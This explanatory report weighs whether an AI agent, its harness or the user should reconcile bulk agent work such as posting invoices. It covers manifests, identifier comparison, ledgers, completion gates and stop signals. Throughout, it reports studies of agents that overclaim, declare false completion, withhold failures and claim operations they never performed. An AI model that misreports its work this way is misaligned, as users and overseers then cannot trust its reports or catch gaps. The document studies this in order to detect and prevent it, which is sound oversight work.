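# Whether the agent, the harness or the user should reconcile an AI agent's bulk work

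## What reconciling bulk work means and who can do it

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a file reader, a web browser or a database connection. People give such agents bulk tasks, which apply the same operation to many separate items, like tagging a mailbox of support tickets or entering a month of invoices in an accounting system. Each item is usually easy, but when there are many, an agent can skip some and still report that all are done. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, found that coding agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of the file reviews they were assigned.

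Reconciliation checks for such gaps by comparing a manifest, which lists the items the agent should handle and gives each an identifier, with evidence of what the agent did handle. A mismatch is an item that is missing, duplicated or unexpected. Coverage is the share of the manifest that the agent handled. A competent clerk would reconcile their own work unprompted, but when an agent does the work, it remains unsettled whether the agent, the software that runs it or the person who delegated the work should reconcile it.

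### The agent, the harness and the user

A language model only turns an input, called its context, into an output. Everything else an agent does requires surrounding software, which engineers call the harness. In *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses*, Pan, Zou and colleagues (2026) define the harness by what it determines: what the model sees, which tools it may call, where the state of the work is stored, when validation happens and when the run may stop.

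The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) follows a typical cycle. It loads the model's standing instructions and tools, assembles the conversation so far and calls the model. If the output is a final answer, the harness delivers it. If the output contains a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the conversation and checks whether the conversation is long enough to need condensing. Then it calls the model again. A run over several hundred invoices can repeat this cycle a thousand times, and by the end the model may have only a condensed version of what it did at the start. The harness can keep a full log because it ran every tool call.

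TheTERM "harness" is used in different ways. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) adopts the formula "Agent = Model + Harness", and Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* applies the term to the layer that provides tools and manages context. Asking whether the agent or the harness should check the work only makes sense if the two are separate, so this report uses narrower definitions. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that supplies its context, runs its tool calls, records them and decides whether it continues or stops. The agent is the model acting through that software. A step belongs to the agent when the model's output determines it, and to the harness when fixed code does. The distinction is not always sharp. Pan and colleagues write harness policy in plain language for a model to carry out, though they keep tests, parsers and validators in code because those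 need exact and reproducible behaviour.

In a large job, an agent or the harness often starts other agents, called subagents, to do parts of the task. An agent with 480 invoices might start four subagents and give each 120. It then has to report on work it did not do itself.

The user is the person who delegated the job. Anthropic describes the user as part of the loop, able to interrupt and redirect it at any point. During a bulk task, though, the user is more likely to be doing something else and to come back to a final message.

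### Why an omission is harder to see than a wrong result

Someone inspecting the output can catch a wrong posting by comparing it with the invoice, but they won't find a skipped invoice because it left no record. *AS 2315*, the audit sampling standard of the PCAOB, the board that oversees audits of US public companies, states that an auditor cannot find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. The sample has to come from a source that includes the omitted items, such as shipping documents when the auditor is looking for unrecorded sales.

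People often overlook missing information. Psychologists call this omission neglect, and *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* (2022) describes it as surprisingly hard to avoid. *Making Absence Visible* (Ben Shoshan, Lanir and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to it. The researchers showed 100 people bar charts in which one entity lacked categories that others had, such as a country with no hydroelectric power, and asked how it compared. Only 31% of the answers mentioned an absence when the chart gave a world average for comparison, and 50% did when it gave a few example countries. When the researchers asked what seemed to be missing, the figure rose to about 90%. That question told participants there was something to find, but a user who reads "all 480 processed" gets no such hint.

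Language models show a similar weakness when they work by reading alone. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models a text and a copy with about a tenth of its elements removed, and asked which were missing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model, scored 69.6% on F1, which penalises both missed gaps and false alarms. When the researchers inserted foreign lines instead of removing any, all three models they tested scored at least 86.2%. Sparser gaps made the task harder, which suggests that models would struggle with a job where five items in 480 go missing. Those models date from early 2025, and an agent that can run a script doesn't need to find gaps by reading.

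A year later, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found the same asymmetry in models that check clinical notes against consultation transcripts. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, they measured how often a judge scored a flawed note below the intact version, where 0.5 is chance. Eight judge designs reached 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. They argue that omissions are harder because an open question about what is missing gives the model nothing to check. Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but the better of their two methods still flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions.

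Fox and colleagues also cite a study in which reviewing physicians caught planted omissions about as often as objective errors, and they take the asymmetry between the two to be a trait of machine judges. The bar-chart result doesn't fit that view well. Perhaps the physicians already had a mental list of what a note should contain, the kind of list a manifest puts in writing, and the people looking at charts did not.

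### Counts and identifiers

Suppose an agent is given a manifest of 480 invoices and reports that it processed all 480. This statement of what it did is its self-report, which can be a sentence in the final message or a value in a status field. The system of record is the database, repository or application that stores the results of the work, in this case the accounting system. It holds 473 postings and 7 rejections, each with a reason. These add up to 480, so comparing the counts would show no discrepancy.

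However, five of the postings are duplicates. Suppose the connection dropped partway through, and the agent resent five invoices that had already gone through, then resumed five lines too far down the list. The system has postings for only 468 different invoices, and five invoices have no record.

| | Records in the system | Different invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Posted | 473 | 468 |
| Rejected with a reason | 7 | 7 |
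| Never touched | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 480 | 480 |

Both columns add up to 480, but a count uses only the first. Comparison by identifier checks whether each invoice number on the manifest has a posting or a rejection, then whether each record's number is on the manifest. This identifies the five missing invoices and the five duplicates. The duplicates also matter if the company is about to pay those suppliers twice. Coverage is 475 out of 480, or 99.0%.

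In any bulk job, the number of records minus the number of items on the manifest equals the duplicates, plus the unexpected records, minus the missing items. Here that is 5 + 0 − 5 = 0. The totals can therefore match when errors cancel out, and a mismatch proves there is an error but doesn't identify the item. Random spot checks are also unreliable. A sample of 25 invoices from the manifest has about a 24% chance of including at least one of the missing five, and a sample of 25 postings can't include any of them because they were never posted.

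Archivists use both comparisons and rank them in the same order. *The BagIt File Packaging Format (V1.0)* (Kunze, Littman and colleagues, 2018) specifies a format in which libraries store and transfer digital files. Each package includes a manifest that lists every file exactly once with its checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents. A package may also include its total number of bytes and files, like an accountant's control totals, but the specification allows these totals only as a quick first test. A package counts as complete only if the files in it are exactly those on the manifest.

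Identifiers can also cause errors. Kunze and colleagues warn that one accented file name can have two encodings that look identical on screen, so software can report a file as missing when it is visibly in the folder. They recommend converting both lists to a common form before comparing them. Invoice numbers can similarly fail to match because of leading zeros or stray spaces, and two suppliers can easily use the same number.

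The agent in the example said that it had processed 480 invoices but left five untouched, so its message was both an overclaim and a false success. An overclaim is a self-report of work that the agent's own record shows it did not do. Smyth and colleagues test for it by comparing the final response with the transcript of tool calls, without judging intent. A false success, a term they take from work by Laksh Advani, is a claim of completion that the state of the environment contradicts. A message can be one without being the other. If the posting tool returned "success" 480 times and the database then lost five entries, the agent's claim would match its own record but still be a false success. An agent that posted all 480 correctly but claimed to have read every attached contract when it had opened none would be overclaiming, even though the accounting system would contain no errors.

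### What a clean reconciliation leaves open

Suppose someone finds the five invoices, the agent posts them, someone reverses the duplicates, and every identifier now matches. The postings may still have wrong amounts or be in the wrong accounts, and some of the seven rejections may be mistaken. Reconciliation shows that each item has an outcome, but not that the agent handled it well. Even BagIt's stricter test, which requires every checksum to match, doesn't interpret a file's contents, so it can detect that a scan has changed but not whether it was legible to begin with.

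An agent can complete almost every task in a batch and still fail requirements on most of them. *FilingLoop* (2026) tested agents that review and revise corporate disclosures, and two versions of the system each completed 379 of 380 scheduled tasks. Reconciliation would have found the one missing task in each version. But only 15 of the completed tasks in one version, and 19 in the other, met every requirement.

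Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files they gave to agents, and found that runs which touched every file still missed 32.4% of the defects. This was partly because a file counted as touched if the agent had read a single line unique to it, and 17.8% of the runs that touched every file read fewer than half of the lines. Coverage still mattered, since agents reported a planted defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the evidence for it and 1.8% of the time when they had not.

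### Four jobs

Reconciling bulk work involves four jobs: setting the manifest of items, recording what happened to each item, comparing that record with the manifest, and deciding what to do about any mismatch. The agent, the harness or the user could do any of these jobs, and the jobs can be split between them.

| Job | Agent | Harness | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the manifest | Lists the invoice folder before starting | Runs a set query before the model's first turn | Supplies the list with the request |
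| Record what happened | Writes a status line for each invoice | Logs each tool call and its result | Exports the postings from the accounting system |
| Compare | Reads both lists, or writes a script | Runs fixed code when the agent tries to finish | Matches the lists in a spreadsheet |
| Decide | Retries the missing items, or reports them | Sends the agent back, or ends the run as failed | Delegates again, posts by hand or accepts the gap |

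Reconciliation is only as reliable as the manifest. If the agent lists the folder itself and the listing stops at 475 files when there are more, even a perfect comparison will report full coverage. Under the auditors' rule, the list has to come from a source that contains the items the agent might omit, so it can't come from the agent's output. Even an outside list needs checking. When Fox and colleagues looked for an answer key for their clinical notes, they audited 98 reference notes from two public collections and found that every one differed materially from the transcript of its own consultation. A directory listing also can't settle questions of scope, and the user may be the only one who knows whether "this month's invoices" includes one that arrived at 11 p.m. on the 31st.

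The evidence available for reconciling a job depends on whether the job writes or only reads. A job that writes changes the system of record, which anyone with access can query. A job that only reads, such as a review of 300 contracts, changes nothing there, so the harness's log of tool calls may be the only evidence besides the agent's own report. Whoever keeps the record also has to define what counts as handled, such as whether the model must have been shown a contract's whole text or just one line of it.

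Comparing takes the least judgement of the four. Once both lists are in a common form, a few lines of code can compare them exactly. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) recommends using ordinary code to detect where the agent's claims diverge from the real state. An agent can write and run such code itself, but if it compares the lists by reading them, it is subject to the weakness that Fu and colleagues measured.

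Deciding what to do about a discrepancy is harder to leave entirely to code. Under the standard by Kunze and colleagues, software that finds an error in a package may log it, report it or do something else. A harness can do part of the job with a completion gate, a rule that prevents a run from ending as complete until a condition holds, for example that every invoice number has exactly one posting or one rejection. In the example, the gate would stop the run and could send the agent back for the five missing invoices. It would let the seven rejections through because each has a reason on file. A person with authority over the accounts must decide whether those reasons are good enough to leave seven suppliers unpaid.

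## The case for letting the agent check its own work

Each of the seven rejected invoices in the example had a reason on file, and often only the agent that opened the invoices can give such a reason. Suppose one of the 480 files is a supplier's monthly statement and another is a reminder about a bill the company has already paid. Code that compares file names with postings would report both as missing, and someone would have to open them to learn that nothing is wrong. The agent has just read them, so it can record each exclusion with its reason.

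Reading the items can also change the manifest. If one scanned PDF holds three invoices, the 480 files contain 482 invoices, and a list of file names made before the work began is too short. Some research tasks start with no list. An agent that has to summarise every court ruling citing a certain statute builds the manifest as it searches, and compiling it in advance would require doing much of the job first.

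An agent that checks its own work can also repair the gaps it finds, because it still has its tools and its access to the accounting system, while a user who finds a gap the next morning has to explain the job again. Agents usually have actions left for such repairs. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that act as advocates for patients, 71% of the 1,053 incomplete runs ended because the agent called a finish command with required work still open. Only 219 runs reached the limit on actions. A check wouldn't have rescued all of the runs that ended early, though, because the main reason agents fell short was that they did not find how to reach the required outcome.

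Self-checking also doesn't require an engineer to write code for each task. A company that enters invoices every month can pay an engineer to build a check, but someone who asks an assistant to rename 300 photographs won't. A general-purpose harness logs every command but has no definition of an item, and one command may rename all 300 photographs while the next renames none. The agent has both the request and the files, so it can write a few lines of code to compare them. In many one-off chats, nothing will check the work unless the agent does. Anthropic considers work on model honesty most critical where people cannot verify correctness themselves, and a user who has only the final message is close to that position.

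### Recalling a total and computing one

An agent can check its own work by looking back over its conversation and stating how many invoices it handled, or by running a script that compares the folder with the accounting system by invoice number. A recalled total is a prediction from whatever text remains in the model's context. The script computes its answer from the current data, so the length of the conversation doesn't affect it.

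Recent work on counting suggests that recall is a poor basis for reconciliation. Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, scattered short records through long passages of prose and asked open-weight models how many there were. In passages of about 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), the median accuracy of models that answered directly was 100% with three records, 30% with ten and 0% with twenty. Letting models reason in writing before answering raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points across the twelve groups of models tested. Longer passages still reduced accuracy. With five records to count, the reasoning version of an 8-billion-parameter Ministral model was right 97% of the time in the short passages and 70% in passages of 20,000 tokens.

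Shan and colleagues attribute the difference to how the models retrieve the records. A model that answers directly spreads its attention over all the records, and its representation of the count gets noisier as their number grows. A reasoning model lists them one by one and updates an internal tally, which works better but requires every step to succeed. If each of N steps fails independently with probability γ, the model reaches the right total with probability (1 − γ)^N. With one error per thousand steps on average, it would count 480 invoices correctly about 62% of the time.

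Other studies have more mixed results. In *The Position Curse* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model counted plain lists of up to 20 items with 96% accuracy, and the 9-billion-parameter model reached 100%. But *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (2026) found that accuracy depended on what kind of thing the model was counting, even in clean lists without duplicates. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) used strings of one repeated item and measured the length at which models no longer gave the exact count most of the time. Written reasoning brought no median gain in that length across 77 matched comparisons.

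Reasoning may have helped in Shan's experiment because the records were distinct, so the model could name each one as it went. Invoices have numbers, so reasoning should help with them too. But the transcript of a bulk task has pages of tool output between items, which makes it more like Shan's long passages than a list. The largest commercial models may well count further than the open models in these studies, but no model can recount invoices from a conversation after the harness has condensed it and dropped them.

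### Whether models find their own mistakes

*CyberCorrect* (2026) starts from the older, discouraging finding that language models often can't correct their reasoning without an external signal, and sometimes change right answers to wrong ones. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) separated detecting an error from locating and fixing it, and found that weaker models corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one. It tested old models, including GPT-3.5.

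Most of this work concerns models that can consult only their own answers. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reviews the recent literature and still describes self-correction as limited "without external feedback". An agent that queries the accounting system for missing invoice numbers gets external feedback. The research is therefore strong evidence against letting an agent check its work by rereading its own summary, but much weaker evidence against letting it check by running a query.

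Newer experiments point to a different weakness. A model can fail to report a gap that it is able to identify. Rocchia (2026), in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol logs of agent work in which a tool had accepted a broad query but never returned the results. Each log ended with a question that only those results could answer. When Rocchia asked directly whether any tool call had left data missing, the model answered yes for all 110 logs. He then asked it to answer the final question in 100 of the logs and append a structured record with a section for anything unresolved. In 71 cases the model stated in the record that nothing was unresolved, and in a second run it did so in 70.

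The record added nothing to the answer it came with. In the second run, a judge model found 70 answers that left out the missing data, and it was missing from all of their records too. Simply telling the model to be honest helped more, reducing such answers from 73 to 9 in 100, although in most of the others the model mentioned the problem but still used the outdated results. This is one author's study of one model at a low reasoning setting, and the model was reading logs of work it had not done. Even so, a status field for "items outstanding" is a weak safeguard if the agent fills it in along with its final message.

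Chen and Arifuzzaman, in *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, found something similar in data preparation, where the hidden hazards included undeclared partial coverage. They required Claude Haiku 4.5 to ask about hazards while planning, and the rate at which it raised them rose from about 0.74 to 0.90. A later step, in which the model criticised its result and tried again, contributed only about 6% of the gain. Their scoring relied partly on keywords, so a passing mention could count as raising a hazard. For a bulk task, the result favours having the agent write down at the start which lists it will compare over telling it to double-check at the end.

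Immediate repair can do harm if the gap isn't real. The benchmark in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) contains 365 tasks in which an agent later receives a message wrongly attributing a problem to its correct work. Agents sometimes damaged the work in response, and they did so more often when they had just finished it than when saved evidence supported it. In the invoice job, a dropped leading zero could make a posted invoice look missing, and the agent would then post it again. Querying the system again before each repair would give the agent similar evidence about its work.

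### Ledgers and completion checks

An agent can work from a ledger, a running record of what is settled and what is still open, instead of reconstructing its progress at the end. Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this on search agents in *When Is Enough Not Enough?*, using 215 questions, each with at least three independent conditions for a valid answer. The conditions work like a short manifest. Ko and colleagues call it illusory completion when an agent treats a question as solved although some condition remains unverified or violated.

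To detect this, they had a separate model, gpt-oss-120b, read each run step by step. For every condition it recorded whether the search results supported it and whether the agent believed that they did. The mismatches fell into four patterns:

- bare assertion, where the agent claims a condition holds without evidence;
- overlooked refutation, where it ignores evidence against a condition;
- stagnation, where it repeats searches that bring nothing new and then gives up;
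- premature exit, where it stops without ever addressing a condition.

Of these failures, premature exit is most like skipping an invoice. More training and larger models didn't reduce all of the failures equally. Tongyi DeepResearch, the most accurate agent in the study, exited prematurely less often than a simpler agent built on gpt-oss-20b (33% against 55%) but made more bare assertions (20% against 7%).

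Ko and colleagues then built LiveLedger, which updates the evidence for each condition after every step and puts the current state in the agent's context. They added it to Tongyi DeepResearch and to two agents that use ReAct, a standard loop of reasoning and tool calls.

| Agent | Accuracy without ledger | Accuracy with ledger | Unsupported answers without | Unsupported answers with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
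| Tongyi DeepResearch | 56.7% | 58.9% | 52.1% | 51.4% |
| ReAct, gpt-oss-20b | 36.3% | 41.4% | 62.8% | 57.7% |
| ReAct, gpt-oss-120b | 39.1% | 50.7% | 76.3% | 49.8% |

An answer counts as unsupported here if the evidence fails to establish even one condition. Tongyi DeepResearch's gain is about five questions out of 215, which is hard to distinguish from noise. The large ReAct agent improved much more, and its premature exits fell from 60% to about a third. The small one also made fewer premature exits, but it stagnated more often and made more bare assertions. Forcing the large agent to keep searching without a ledger reduced unsupported answers to 52.9%, but took about 27 extra turns and raised accuracy only to 41.3%.

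The figures for unsupported answers may make the large ReAct agent look better than it is, because the same model kept the agent's ledger and graded its evidence. The accuracy figures are more reliable because GPT-5 judged accuracy separately. The results also may not carry over from three or four conditions to 480 invoices.

LiveLedger is only partly a self-check, because the agent reads the ledger but a separate model call writes it, even when both use the same model. In *Omni-Decision* (2026), only fixed code writes the ledger, which counts as ready only when no blocking need is open, every required value is verified and no conflict remains. An agent can imitate some of this in an ordinary file by keeping all 480 original lines, adding any new items it finds and marking exclusions with a reason instead of deleting them, so that someone else can review the reasons.

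Keeping a good ledger doesn't guarantee that the agent will act on it. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) examined search agents that kept querying a failing source after judging its results useless. The researchers gave the agents a running count in case they were losing track, but the agents still did not stop in response. That result is exploratory and comes from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

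A completion check can stop an agent from ending a task too early. *StructAgent* (2026) describes a spreadsheet task that required the host cities of three conferences over seven years. The agent claimed to be done with 8 of the 21 cells filled, but an auditing step reread the cells, rejected the claim and kept the task open until all 21 had a city. A baseline without that step left many cells blank and pasted a search query into one. This is a single illustrative case, and the grid made it obvious which items were required. A check can't catch a requirement that is missing from the list it uses. In *DevicesWorld* (2026), where tasks span several devices, agents broke tasks into explicit subtasks and still missed requirements such as sending a text message.

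### Training models to admit failure

Better prompts and ledgers don't change the model itself, but training could make its reports more honest. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes one attempt with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After answering, the model responds to a system message by writing a confession that lists the instructions the answer should have satisfied, assesses whether it did and notes any uncertainties. During training, a separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. Admitting a violation never lowers the reward for the main answer, so the model has no incentive to hide one.

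In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess it in 4.4% of cases on average. In one example, a prompt asked for sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote those numbers after its sentences, but the lengths didn't match, and it admitted this in its confession. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and did not use the method in large-scale training.

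*Split Personality Training* (2026) puts an honest persona in a small set of added weights that are switched off while the main model works, so training the persona can't change the model's ordinary behaviour. The paper contrasts this method with confessions and with self-report fine-tuning, which teaches a model to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. Models given this fine-tuning also admitted hidden objectives in adversarial tests.

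OpenAI found that almost all the misses in confessions occurred when instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake, which is the most important result for bulk work. An agent that resumed five lines too far down a list of invoices can honestly report no mistakes, because nothing in its context marks the five invoices as skipped. A script can find gaps the agent doesn't know about, so it complements honesty training, which addresses agents that hide gaps they do know about.

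### What a script leaves unsolved

The main objection to self-checking is that the agent controls the check. It chooses the script's inputs, decides whether to run it and reports the result. Using a script solves part of this problem because the comparison no longer depends on the model's memory or its ability to notice missing items. The harness also logs the code and its output, so someone else can rerun the comparison or check the agent's summary against the output, which they couldn't do if the agent had only recalled a total from context.

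The choice of inputs remains the most serious weakness. If the agent compares the folder with its own progress file, which has 480 lines marked "done", the script finds no difference and misses the five postings absent from the accounting system. *DevicesWorld* reports that agents frequently take this kind of shortcut, confirming only that a file exists or that a command succeeded, without inspecting the content. Querying the accounting system directly would reveal the missing postings, but the script would still miss any invoice that the agent wrongly left off the manifest.

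An agent may also skip the check. According to *DevicesWorld*, current agents don't consistently reopen or query a result after an important write. The user can explicitly ask for the script, but has to open the log to see whether it ran.

Even an agent that runs the script may misreport the result. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested 11 agents on simple reading, writing and search tasks in constrained environments, and found that they withheld failures and claimed operations they had not performed. In *BABA-Bench*, 233 of the 717 final summaries that clearly claimed completion came from runs that had not reached every required outcome. Smyth and colleagues recorded an agent that opened 41 of 100 source files and told the user it had read the full source. A file-by-file comparison would have contradicted that claim, but a user who read only the final message would not have seen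 the comparison's output.

*Bounded Loops* (2026) uses a check that the agent cannot write to, rather than the agent's report, to decide whether work is complete. Someone still has to measure how often that check accepts unfinished work. The paper also cites research by Chen and colleagues on embodied agents, in which systems that reached the goal about equally often differed by up to 19.7 percentage points in measured success. Some had reported unfinished work as complete, while others had finished without recognising it. A company could build an external check for its monthly invoices. Nobody will build one for the 300 photographs, so the best evidence available to that user is a file name comparison that the agent runs on the actual folder, with the script and its output left visible in the conversation.

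## The case for putting the check in the harness

An engineer who builds a check for a company's monthly invoices can put it in the harness, which already runs every tool call and controls when the agent may stop. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, lists six components of a harness, and reconciliation uses two of them, a store for the state of the work and a layer for verification.

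### How the harness reconciles a batch

Before the model's first turn, the harness saves the manifest where the agent can't edit it. It gives the agent one invoice at a time and queries the accounting system after each to check the result. After the last invoice, it compares the manifest with those results by identifier and ends the run as complete only if they match.

```
manifest = invoice numbers in the inbox folder
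tries[n] = 0 for every n in manifest

repeat:
    recorded = numbers posted or rejected in this batch   # from the accounting system
    missing  = manifest - recorded
    todo     = numbers in missing with fewer than 3 tries
    if todo is empty: leave the loop
    n = first number in todo
    tries[n] = tries[n] + 1
    run the agent on invoice n

duplicates = numbers with more than one record
unexpected = recorded - manifest

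if missing, duplicates and unexpected are all empty:
    end the run as COMPLETE
else:
    end the run as INCOMPLETE and list all three
```

The minus sign is a set difference, so `manifest - recorded` contains every invoice number on the manifest that has neither a posting nor a rejection. At the start, it contains all 480. It shrinks by one each time the agent posts an invoice or rejects one with a reason.

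Suppose the connection drops just after the accounting system accepts invoice 212. In the earlier example, the agent resent five invoices and then resumed five lines too far down. Here the harness queries the system, finds invoice 212 and moves on to 213, so the agent doesn't have to work out where it was. The loop ends with 473 postings and 7 rejections, each with a different invoice number. If the agent still resends invoice 212 within its own turn, before the harness queries the system, the number appears under `duplicates` and the run ends as incomplete.

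The harness takes each status from the accounting system because the posting tool's reply is weaker evidence. For example, a timeout doesn't show whether the posting went through. For jobs that only read data, the tool log may be the only evidence.

The loop also repeats the query on every pass instead of relying on an earlier result. In *Who Holds the Pen?*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a harness keeps old results after a change to something they depended on, such as a file or an input. Without a rule that expired those results, the outdated evidence still counted towards completion after all 248 changes they made.

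Some jobs can't be split into single items. An agent that matches credit notes to invoices, for example, has to see many documents at once. For these jobs, the harness can let the agent run the whole batch and use only the final comparison to decide whether the job is complete. In the original example, the harness could send the agent back for the five missing invoices but leave the five duplicates to a person, since reversing the wrong posting would create a new gap.

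### Bookkeeping as a job for code

Tracking which invoices remain takes no judgement, so supporters of this arrangement argue that ordinary code should do it. The blogger brian argues in *agents need control flow, not more prompts* that reliability requires "moving logic out of prose and into runtime", and that without checks in code, someone has to watch the agent throughout, audit everything afterwards or take the output on faith. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* separates computational controls, such as automated tests of module boundaries, from inferential ones, such as review instructions for a model, and comparing two lists of invoice numbers belongs in the first group.

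When bsuh posted the essay to Hacker News, a commenter called 827a described a case close to the invoice job. The commenter's team had an agent that tested an application against about 200 requirements files. They first told the model to go through the directory and make a to-do item for each file, but this began to fail after about 30 files. The agent sometimes missed a file or tested the same group three times, and an error in one file could lead it to retest four others. The team then wrote a simple loop that called the model once for each test case and saved the result. The commenter called the new system "a billion times more reliable".

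This is one team's recollection, mostly of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which newer models have since replaced. Another commenter in the thread left a coding agent working from its own to-do list for hours, and it finished without obvious problems. The team's loop also didn't reconcile the work at the end. It prevented omissions by not letting the model choose the next file.

Supporters also argue that whoever did the work shouldn't certify it. In SpecHarness, the system that Li and colleagues built, the agent can request completion but can't grant it. The system turns requirements in the task's instructions into a ledger of obligations. An entry changes only when a trusted check supplies evidence, and the run can't finish until the evidence supports every mandatory entry. *Bounded Loops* describes a contrasting harness that DeepSeek released in August 2026. The harness's documentation describes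 completion as "worker self-declaration" and leaves an independent evaluator for later.

Li and colleagues tested SpecHarness with seven models on SkillsBench, a set of 87 tasks in which agents use tools and produce files. The average share of runs that passed the benchmark's tests rose from 61.1% to 73.1%. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the pass rate was 71.3% without a gate, 79.3% with a version of an existing completion gate and 85.1% with SpecHarness. The full system also gave the agent feedback and chances to repair its work, and the researchers did not equalize computing effort across the setups, so extra attempts may explain part of the gain.

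They also report that the share of runs accepted as complete despite failing the tests fell from 32.8% to 12.8%. That figure calls for more caution, because in two of their comparison set-ups passing runs and wrongly accepted runs add up to more than 100%, although by the paper's definitions no run can be both. There is little evidence from elsewhere. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (2026) describes a system that also separates proposing completion from accepting it, but the paper claims no advantage over systems without a gate.

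### Progress reports as a stop signal

Every harness has some rule for ending a run, but the rule often depends on a signal from the model. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) examines what determines whether a run continues in 17 widely used agent frameworks. In 13 the model generates the signal, in 3 the framework's code computes it, and in the last one the documentation doesn't make clear which does. The model's signal can be a set phrase, a call to a special finishing tool or a reply without a tool call. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, records a run as finished when the model replies with text alone, even if the model has stopped partway through the task. The researchers picked the 17 frameworks by hand, so the count shows that the practice is common but not how common it is across the industry.

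They tested how reliable such signals are by adding a reporting requirement to τ²-bench, a public benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer of a phone company or a shop. The agent had to end each message to the customer with a tag for one of four stages: gathering information, ready to act, partly done or completed. The researchers found the correct tag by replaying the conversation in a fresh copy of the environment and reading the resulting state. The first two stages can't be told apart from that state, so they accepted either tag before the first action.

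Seven of the eleven models that ran the full set of phone-company tasks included the tag at least 93% of the time, and the other four rarely did. The table shows how often five of those seven reported the correct stage.

| Model | Before acting | Mid-task | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
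| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100.0% | 48.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.6% | 74.1% | 63.8% |

GPT-6 Astra wrapped all its replies in JSON, and GPT-5.6 Sol wrapped about a third of its replies. The benchmark's strict parser rejected the wrapped replies, so Astra scored zero at every stage. The table shows both models' results with the wrapper removed. Reasoning settings also varied between models, so Wang and colleagues don't treat the figures as a ranking.

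The older GPT models lost accuracy once work was under way. Among the five models that did worst mid-task, 82–90% of the well-formed wrong tags were for a stage the task had already passed, and the rest marked the task as completed too early. Astra made its mistakes at the end of tasks, where all of its wrong tags were for an earlier stage. It never reported completion after transferring a customer to a human. On the other tasks, it reported completion only after the customer had indicated that the problem was solved. It may have used "completed" to mean "resolved", which would be sensible for a support agent.

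If a harness stops on the tag, a late report wastes turns and may lead the agent to repeat work, while a premature one leaves work undone. In a version of the benchmark with no simulated customer, one agent declared its task done when the connection speed was 27.5 Mbps, and the run stopped there, although the task required at least 200 Mbps.

Wang and colleagues also built StageIF, a testbed of 12 scripted scenarios in scheduling and customer support. Each scenario pauses a conversation at five points, with the correct response to each set in advance. At four of the points the model should give a report, and at the other it should call a tool without reporting. For example, a user asks the agent to move a meeting and then notify the participants. Once the meeting has moved, the model should report that work remains. Instead it might omit the report, garble it, name the wrong stage or go straight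 to notifying people.

Six of the seven models in the main analysis reported significantly more accurately at the end of a task than earlier, by 29.4 to 89.3 percentage points. In most failures, the model gave no report or made a tool call instead. A low score therefore means that a harness waiting for a report wouldn't get one, but the work may still have gone well, since such a tool call may well advance the task. Telling the model its true stage in the task generally didn't close the gap, and a reminder raised accuracy by at most 9.3 points.

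Delegation may make false reports more likely, which matters when an agent splits a batch among subagents. In one experiment, researchers removed the tool for the unfinished step and said that another system would handle it. False completion reports rose from 6.2% to 64.4% of responses across nine models, although the task was no closer to done. The models may have meant that they had nothing left to do themselves, but a harness that stops when it receives such a report would still leave the step undone. In a separate test, the researchers followed up 820 incorrect reports with a direct question about the step, and every answer claimed again that it was complete.

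### What happens when the harness decides

The same study compared ways of ending a run. Under each arrangement, eight models attempted 12 two-step tasks six times each, for a total of 576 runs. The environment rejected invalid actions, and the researchers judged success by the environment's state. A run stalled if the agent handed control back to a user who had nothing to add.

| What decides whether the run continues | Task finished | Ended on a missing tag | Ended on a false "completed" | Stalled |
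|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage tag in the model's reply | 40.8% | 22.7% | 1.6% | 33.3% |
| Presence of a tool call in the reply | 53.8% | 0% | 0% | 45.5% |
| Task state, read by the harness | 40.8% | 0% | 0% | 59.0% |
| Task state, with permission to use defaults | 81.1% | 0% | 0% | 18.6% |

The stop rule explains only part of the harness's apparently strong result in the last row. In both of the last two rows, the harness detected that the task was unfinished and prompted the model to continue. The prompts differed only in that the more successful one let the agent use default values for missing details, which made a difference of 40.3 points. The first two arrangements also gave this permission, so the last row is the fairer comparison with them. But the harness-run arrangements also changed what prompted the model to continue, and only the tag arrangement included reporting instructions.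 Wang and colleagues therefore compare whole configurations and don't claim that one architecture is better in general. A company also couldn't simply copy the more successful prompt into an invoice job, because permission to use defaults might lead the agent to make up a cost code.

A replay of 336 recorded runs isolates the effect of the stop rule better because it applies each rule to the same runs. Stopping on the model's tag would have given 114 correct endings, and stopping on the environment's state would have given 164.

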